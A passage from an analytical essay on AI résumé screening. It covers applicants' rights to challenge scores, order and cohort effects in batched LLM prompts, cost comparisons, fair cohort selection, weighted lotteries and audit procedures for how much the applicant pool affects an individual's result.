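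If the applicants win, they will be able to correct false information about themselves, which might be their most valuable right. Kistler, for example, could dispute a missing qualification that lowered her Eightfold score. The score runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and, by the company's account, measures how well a candidate matches a job. Applicants will learn less about how they compared with others, because the law doesn't appear to give them a copy of anyone else's report.

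The scale also guarantees ties in a large pool because it has only 11 possible values. Among 400 applicants, at least 37 must have the same score. If a recruiter reads the list from the top and stops halfway through a group of ties, who gets read depends on how that group was ordered. An applicant could receive an accurate copy of her own report and still not know that she lost because of that ordering.

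### Other people's files and the employer's secrets

The other applicants have good reasons to object to disclosure. A résumé can reveal a career break or an illness, and some applicants haven't told their current employer that they are looking for another job. The applicants agreed to let one employer judge them, and C's disappointment doesn't entitle her to read their applications.

But C rarely needs to know who the other applicants are. In Mobley's case, the plaintiffs acknowledged that they did not need applicants' names. She needs the qualifications and scores of people near the cut-off to challenge a ranking, and only the results of reruns to challenge an order effect. Her claim to more detail is stronger if she can point to something specific, such as a qualification missing from her report or a successful colleague with a visibly weaker record.

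American law has long allowed some intrusion on confidentiality so that a rejected person can contest a comparative decision. When the University of Pennsylvania denied Rosalie Tung tenure, she complained of discrimination and said that five men with no better qualifications had received it. The EEOC demanded their files as well as hers. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a special privilege for the confidential peer reviews in those files, partly because the reviews might contain the evidence of discrimination.

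The employer's strongest reason for secrecy is that applicants could exploit the details. Someone who knew that a weaker résumé can help a stronger one might submit a fake rival, as Valkanova and Yordanov warned. That risk is a reason to withhold the exact prompt, but a weak reason to withhold C's own score, the criteria or a cut-off that the employer has already used. If publishing the criteria leads applicants to earn the right certificate, that does the employer little harm.

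Cost is a more serious objection. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered by the case. Nobody could review that many by hand, but software that has already calculated a score can include it in the rejection letter at little expense. An employer could limit reruns to people who request them.

### Letting someone else look

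The simplest compromise is an anonymized comparison, in which the employer removes names and gives C the relevant qualifications and approximate scores of the people just above and below the cut-off. This works in a large pool if the details are common. It fails when a description such as "17 years in the navy, speaks Welsh" fits only one person, and with five internal candidates it may be impossible to hide anyone's identity. As the Houston teachers found, people can't fully check a score that depends on everyone's data if they can see only their own.

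In that situation a court or regulator can examine the full files and tell C only what she needs, as the CJEU proposed. American judges can similarly restrict sensitive evidence to the lawyers and experts in a case. But C has to trust a check she can't repeat, and the process may take longer than most applicants would wait to learn why they missed an interview. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK a proper explanation, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling in 2025.

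An independent auditor could be quicker, particularly for order and cohort effects. The auditor would take the stored files, rerun the selection in 100 random arrangements and report that C got a place in, say, 38 of them. C would learn that the result was close to arbitrary without seeing B's résumé. The report would be worth little if the employer could choose which results to release, or if the auditor used a different model or settings from the original selection. If the vendor has retired the model, a rerun on its successor is only weak evidence of what happened.

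A successful challenge may harm another applicant. If C shows that her score should have been 79, she displaces B from the top two, but B may have already resigned from another job to take the position. American courts are generally reluctant to remove an innocent employee, and may instead award the successful challenger pay or the next suitable vacancy. This conflict doesn't arise when everyone who reaches a pass mark is accepted.

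## Selection procedures that limit dependence on the pool

An employer can prevent some of these disputes by changing how it selects people. If there are only two places, C's result will always depend partly on the other applicants. But the employer can stop the other résumés in the prompt and the order of the files from changing its judgment of her, and it can reduce the harm from small errors near the cut-off.

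### Scoring each person alone

The simplest procedure is to score every applicant in a separate prompt against the same written criteria, then sort the scores. This removes order effects and cohort effects because each prompt contains only one applicant's résumé. The employer also has to set any pass mark in advance instead of using the pool's median.

Separate scores can still change for reasons unrelated to merit. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* used 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations. The researchers presented each résumé in five ways: as bullet points, with redundant wording, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the scrambled layout that can result from extracting text from a file. A program rejected versions that changed the facts. Six small open models scored the résumés one at a time, and the researchers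 then compared the candidates' scores in pairs.

Changing the presentation altered the result in 28.5 to 45.6 percent of these comparisons, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B recognized the stronger candidate most often, in 78 percent of the pairs that had one, but 29.6 percent of its results changed. A scrambled layout changed 47 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's results, and redundant wording changed 25 percent.

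The risk to a typical applicant is probably lower. About a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, and a shift from a narrow lead to a tie counted as a change. The study also doesn't report how often results changed when a model scored identical résumés again. Still, C could lose a place because of how her PDF converts to text. Asking all applicants to fill in the same form would reduce this problem, but not differences in how well they write.

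Separate prompts cost more because the model has to process the instructions each time. Many providers charge much less for text at the start of a prompt that they have recently processed and stored, which they call caching. Xie and Alanwar give the input cost per item, where S is the length of the shared instructions in tokens, L the length of an item, k the number of items in a batch, and c the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price:

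alone, with caching = c × S + L

in a batch, without caching = S ÷ k + L

Suppose the instructions and job description take 2,000 tokens, each résumé takes 1,000, a batch holds 25 résumés, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. Scoring applicants one at a time then costs the equivalent of 1,200 full-price tokens each, 11 percent more than the 1,080 each in a batch. Without caching, it would cost 3,000 tokens each, nearly three times as much as in a batch. Caching works only if the employer puts the instructions before the résumé.

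### Averaging over many orders

An employer that wants the model to assess applicants together can run the same batch in several random orders and take the majority verdict. Applicant C then appears sometimes near the top and sometimes near the bottom, so the effects of position tend to cancel out. Reordering doesn't remove the effect of who else is in her batch, because the same people are in it every time.

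Xie and Alanwar put each item in two random batches, ran each batch in nine orders, and checked whether the item's majority verdicts in the two batches agreed. Majority votes over three orders left 71 to 76 percent of the disagreements that single orders had produced. Five orders left 60 to 69 percent, and nine left 52 to 60 percent but required nine times as many runs as a single order.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with average scores than with votes. Let V be the variance in an item's score that comes from who is in the batch, and W the variance from everything else about the arrangement. After averaging over m orders:

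remaining variance = V + W ÷ m

In this experiment, V was about 17 percent of the total variance and W was the other 83 percent. Averaging over nine orders divides W by nine, which leaves 17 + 83 ÷ 9 = 26.2 percent of the variance. The number of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of the variance, so about 51 percent of them remain (the square root of 0.262). With unlimited orders, about 41 percent would remain, because averaging does not reduce V. Voting does slightly worse than averaging because it discards how close each verdict was.

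Drawing new neighbours each time also averages out the effect of the batch, but the result can still differ from the verdict C would get alone. The majority verdict from 15 random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone for 8.4 to 17.8 percent of items, compared with 10.9 to 19.8 percent for a single batch. Neither verdict is necessarily correct, but an employer that has promised to judge C separately can't keep that promise by judging her in 15 different groups.

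Averaging over orders makes more sense when places are limited and the whole pool fits into one prompt. The model then compares candidate C only with actual rivals, and averaging removes the accidental effect of the order in which they appear.

### Comparing everyone with the same reference

Some qualities are easier to compare than to score. For these, an employer can compare each applicant with the same reference résumé rather than with other applicants.

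*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on AI models' answers, not on people. Comparing 22 models in every possible pair on 750 tasks took 173,250 comparisons, while comparing them all with one reference model took about 16,500. But the ranking depended on the reference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference reversed the order of about 2 percent of pairs relative to the full set of comparisons, and the worst reversed about 9 percent.

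The worst reference was o3, the strongest model in the study. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 tasks, so those tasks gave no information about which of the others was better. Weak references are also uninformative, because nearly every model beats them. Models from the middle of the ranking worked best.

An employer has one résumé per applicant instead of 750 answers, so one reference can only sort people into better, equal and worse. Suppose the reference résumé deserves a 76, and applicants A and B beat it and get the two places. If A withdraws, the employer has no basis for choosing between C and D, who both lost to the reference. A second reference that deserves about a 72 would separate them. The most useful references are close to the likely cut-off, which an employer can estimate from previous years. If the employer chose a reference from the middle of the current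 pool, the results would depend on the pool again.

Comparing each applicant's résumé with a reference résumé removes the effect of other applicants on the result. The order of the two résumés in the prompt can still matter, so the employer has to run each comparison in both orders. The choice of reference can also favour some kinds of applicant. If a rejected applicant asks why she was turned down, the employer can show her an invented reference without revealing anyone's private information.

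### Training a model to ignore position

*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* tests a change to the model itself. The model ranked lists of 15 résumés, one of which matched the job, with the matching résumé placed in each of the 15 positions in turn. It got 1 point for ranking that résumé first, a half for second, a third for third, and so on. The average score differed by 0.208 between the best and worst positions after ordinary training, and by 0.014 with the paper's design.

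In this design, most of the text in a résumé can affect only the processing of that résumé, while a few special tokens carry information between applicants. The model also processes each résumé as if it came straight after the job description, so the last résumé is no further from the description than the first. The résumés get random labels during training. The ordinary model had learned to favour the label "A", which explained much of its apparent preference for the first résumé.

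This nearly removes the average effect of position, but position may change some individual results. The other applicants can still affect the result, because the special tokens let the model compare applicants. The model was trained on past matches between people and jobs, so it could repeat recruiters' mistakes whatever the applicant's position. An employer that rents a closed model can't make these changes.

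A stricter design would block all information from passing between résumés, including through earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar recommend either this design or separate prompts as the reliable way to make verdicts independent.

The table shows how many résumés a model would have to process for a pool of 400, counting a résumé each time it appears in a prompt.

| Procedure | Résumés processed | Dependence that remains, apart from scarcity |
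|---|---|---|
| Score each person alone | 400 | none, if the pass mark is fixed |
| Batches of 25, one order | 400 | order and neighbours |
| Batches of 25, nine orders | 3,600 | neighbours, and some effect of order |
| One fixed reference, both orders | 1,600 | none, if the reference is from outside the pool |
| Every pair, both orders | 319,200 | rivals can affect the ranking |
| Position-robust model, one order | 400, plus training | neighbours |

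### Choosing exactly k people

Once an employer has judged everyone, it still has to fill the places, and this step can be unfair even if the judgments were fair. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, analysed this using a definition called individual fairness, which says that similar people should have similar chances:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ d(u, v)

Here p is a person's chance of selection, and d measures, from 0 to 1, how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. If C and D are equally qualified, d is 0 and they must have the same chance. The definition doesn't include a way to measure d, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

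The cohort selection problem is to choose exactly k people while keeping everyone's final chances within these limits. Suppose C and D differ by 0.1, and a rule that judges each person alone accepts C with probability 0.8 and D with probability 0.7, which is fair by the definition. Now suppose they are competing for one place. The employer goes through the files in order and gives the place to the first person the rule accepts, or to the last person if nobody before them was accepted. If C's file is first, C has a 0.8 chance of getting the place and D has a 0.2 chance. The gap is 0.6, six times the limit, although the rule has not changed.

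Dwork and Ilvento show that shuffling the files first solves the problem. When C is first, C's chance is 0.8. When D is first, C gets the place only if the rule rejects D, which happens with probability 0.3. Averaged over the two orders, C's chance is 0.55 and D's is 0.45, so the gap is back to 0.1. They prove that this works for any fair rule and any number of places.

If the rule accepts too few people after shuffling, the last few in line get the remaining places regardless of merit. Dwork and Ilvento therefore propose a second method, which draws a group of k people at random, with each possible group's chance proportional to the sum of its members' probabilities. The table compares the two methods for two places and three applicants, with E as the third.

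| Method | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applied to each person alone | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Shuffle, then apply the rule | 78% | 70% | 52% |
| Weighted draw of a group | 70% | 67.5% | 62.5% |

Dwork and Ilvento expect the weighted draw to choose better people in general, but it does worse here. It is equivalent to drawing one person with chances proportional to the rule's probabilities and filling the other places by a lottery with equal chances. With ten places, that lottery would fill nine, which few employers would accept.

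*Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2020) looks for methods that stay fair while choosing the most useful group. In this example, the rule's probabilities already add up to two, the number of places available, so the employer can keep them exactly by choosing C and D half the time, C and E 30 percent of the time, and D and E 20 percent of the time.

These methods remove the advantage of being early in the queue, but everyone's chances still fall when more people apply. They also need a closed pool, which a deadline can provide. If an employer has two places, must answer each applicant immediately and doesn't know how many will come, it has to accept the first two in case nobody else applies, which leaves an equally good third applicant with no chance.

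### Bands and lotteries

A sorted list ranks a 74 above a 71 even if the scores are too imprecise to show a real difference. One remedy is to group scores into bands and treat all scores in a band as equal, as Chicago did with its fire department exam. This may also be easier to defend under the Uniform Guidelines, which can require more evidence for a ranking than for a pass mark. But close scores can still fall in different bands. If one band covers 70 to 74 and the next covers 75 to 79, C's 74 counts the same as D's 71 and less than a 75.

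Research funders such as the Swiss National Science Foundation have combined bands with lotteries. Typically, a funder accepts the best proposals, rejects the weakest and draws lots among those in the middle, so reviewers spend less time arguing over tiny differences. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) show in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that a small score change at the edge of the middle band can still greatly change a proposal's chances. In their example, eight proposals compete for two grants. The best proposal gets one, and two others have an even chance of the second. If another proposal gains one point and joins the draw, its chance rises from zero to a third, while the chances of the other two fall from a half to a third. With real reviews, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points under existing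 designs.

Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, increases a person's chance steadily with the score. Suppose each point is worth 10 percentage points:

chance = 0.1 × (score − t), but never below 0 or above 1

The employer sets t so that the chances add up to the number of places. For the five applicants and two places, t is 71. E's chance is zero in every row of this table.

| Situation | A | B | C | D |
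|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 82, 78, 74, 71 and 60 | 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| C scores 75 instead | 100% | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| A withdraws | – | 100% | 65% | 35% |
| A withdraws and batching lowers C to 68 | – | 100% | 35% | 65% |

One extra point for C now changes her chance by only five percentage points. The lottery also limits the harm from batching. Under top-k selection, the fall in C's score from 74 to 68 would lose her a certain place once A had withdrawn, whereas here it lowers her chance by 30 percentage points. However, the employer sometimes chooses C over B, so with the original scores the expected total for the two people chosen is 158.8 instead of 160. If each point changed the chances by less, the lottery would be less sensitive to errors, but the expected total would fall further.

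### The case for randomizing, and the objections

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, give two main reasons for lotteries. The first, which they take from Broome, is that someone with a slightly weaker claim should still get some chance. The second is that a fixed ranking treats uncertain predictions as certain, so the people it misjudges have no chance, possibly at many employers at once.

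One proposed procedure is a partial lottery. If there are 100 places, the top 50 people each get one outright, and the next 100 compete for the other 50 in a lottery weighted by score. In one simulation, this lowered the expected quality of the selection by about 2 percent, but when there were more than two decision-makers, it reduced the share of people rejected by all of them by over 20 percent. Another test used Swiss data to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year and so most needed help. Choosing the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63 percent of the time, and the partial lottery reduced this by only 0.8 percent.

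The philosopher Brad Hooker argued against Broome that a weighted lottery could let one person die by giving the medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger. This is a strong objection to including everyone in the draw, but a much weaker one to a lottery confined to people near the cut-off, which is why Jain and colleagues recommend that kind of lottery.

Another objection is that nobody can calculate how strong people's claims are. Jain and colleagues reply that ranking people has the same difficulty, since it also requires deciding what to count. That seems right, but it leaves open which weights an employer should use.

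Employers may object most that choosing by lot lowers the quality of the people they hire. Jain and colleagues answer that this loss may be an illusion when predictions are uncertain, but that is only partly convincing. If people who score 74 do slightly better on average than people who score 71, choosing between them by lot lowers expected performance, even if nobody can tell which individual is better. The stronger reply is that the loss is small near the cut-off, and an employer can estimate it before deciding.

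People may also dislike lotteries. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a survey in which participants strongly disliked random choice as a way to settle disagreements between models. The researchers suggest that machine learning may make people expect a best answer that the system could learn. The participants' dislike doesn't show that lotteries are unfair, but an employer that uses one would have to explain why.

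Lotteries are also wrong for some decisions. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials, where each defendant is entitled to a judgment on the facts. The same reasoning applies when an employer has promised an interview to everyone who scores at least 70. Interviews are not scarce in this case, so if C's score is uncertain, the employer should assess her again or interview her.

### Testing how much the pool matters

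An auditor can turn the reruns that C might request into a standard test. For her file in a batch of 25, it has five steps:

1. Run the original prompt 100 times without changing anything. This gives the rerun baseline.
2. Keep C's file in the same position and shuffle the other 24, using a new order each time for 100 runs.
3. Shuffle the whole batch, including C's file, for another 100 runs.
4. Return C's file to its original position and draw 24 new neighbours from the pool for each of another 100 runs.
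5. Report how often the decision differed from the original in each step, next to the baseline.

Suppose C originally failed, and she passes in 2 percent of the reruns, 20 percent of the runs with shuffled neighbours, 24 percent with the whole batch shuffled and 30 percent with new neighbours. The 2 percent is ordinary variation. Most of the rise from 2 to 30 percent comes from order, since shuffling the same 24 people raises her pass rate to 20 percent. The new neighbours also arrived in a new order, so the auditor shouldn't attribute the whole 30 percent to who they were.

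When Xie and Alanwar ran the same prompts one at a time instead of together, 0.5 to 2.1 percent of decisions on comments and student answers changed. An auditor should also try the other trivial changes they tested, such as new labels and reworded instructions, because these can have a larger effect than a rerun. To test for contrast effects, the auditor can place C's file among the strongest 24 résumés in the pool and then among the weakest 24.

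For a routine test that takes less work and covers every applicant instead of one, an auditor can screen the whole pool three more times: once with identical prompts, once with the same batches in a new order, and once with new random batches. If about 12 percent of decisions change in a pool of 400, the margin of error is roughly 3 percentage points. The auditor should report the result separately for people who passed and people near the cut-off, because a large number of clear rejections can make the overall rate misleadingly low.

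At 1,000 tokens per résumé, these three extra screenings use about 1.2 million input tokens, not counting instructions. The 400 runs for C alone use about 10 million, because each prompt contains 25 résumés. It therefore makes sense to test the whole pool regularly and save the longer test for applicants who challenge a decision. An employer that already scores everyone in separate prompts doesn't need to test whether order or neighbours affect the scores, and can spend the money on checking whether a different layout of the same résumé changes the result.
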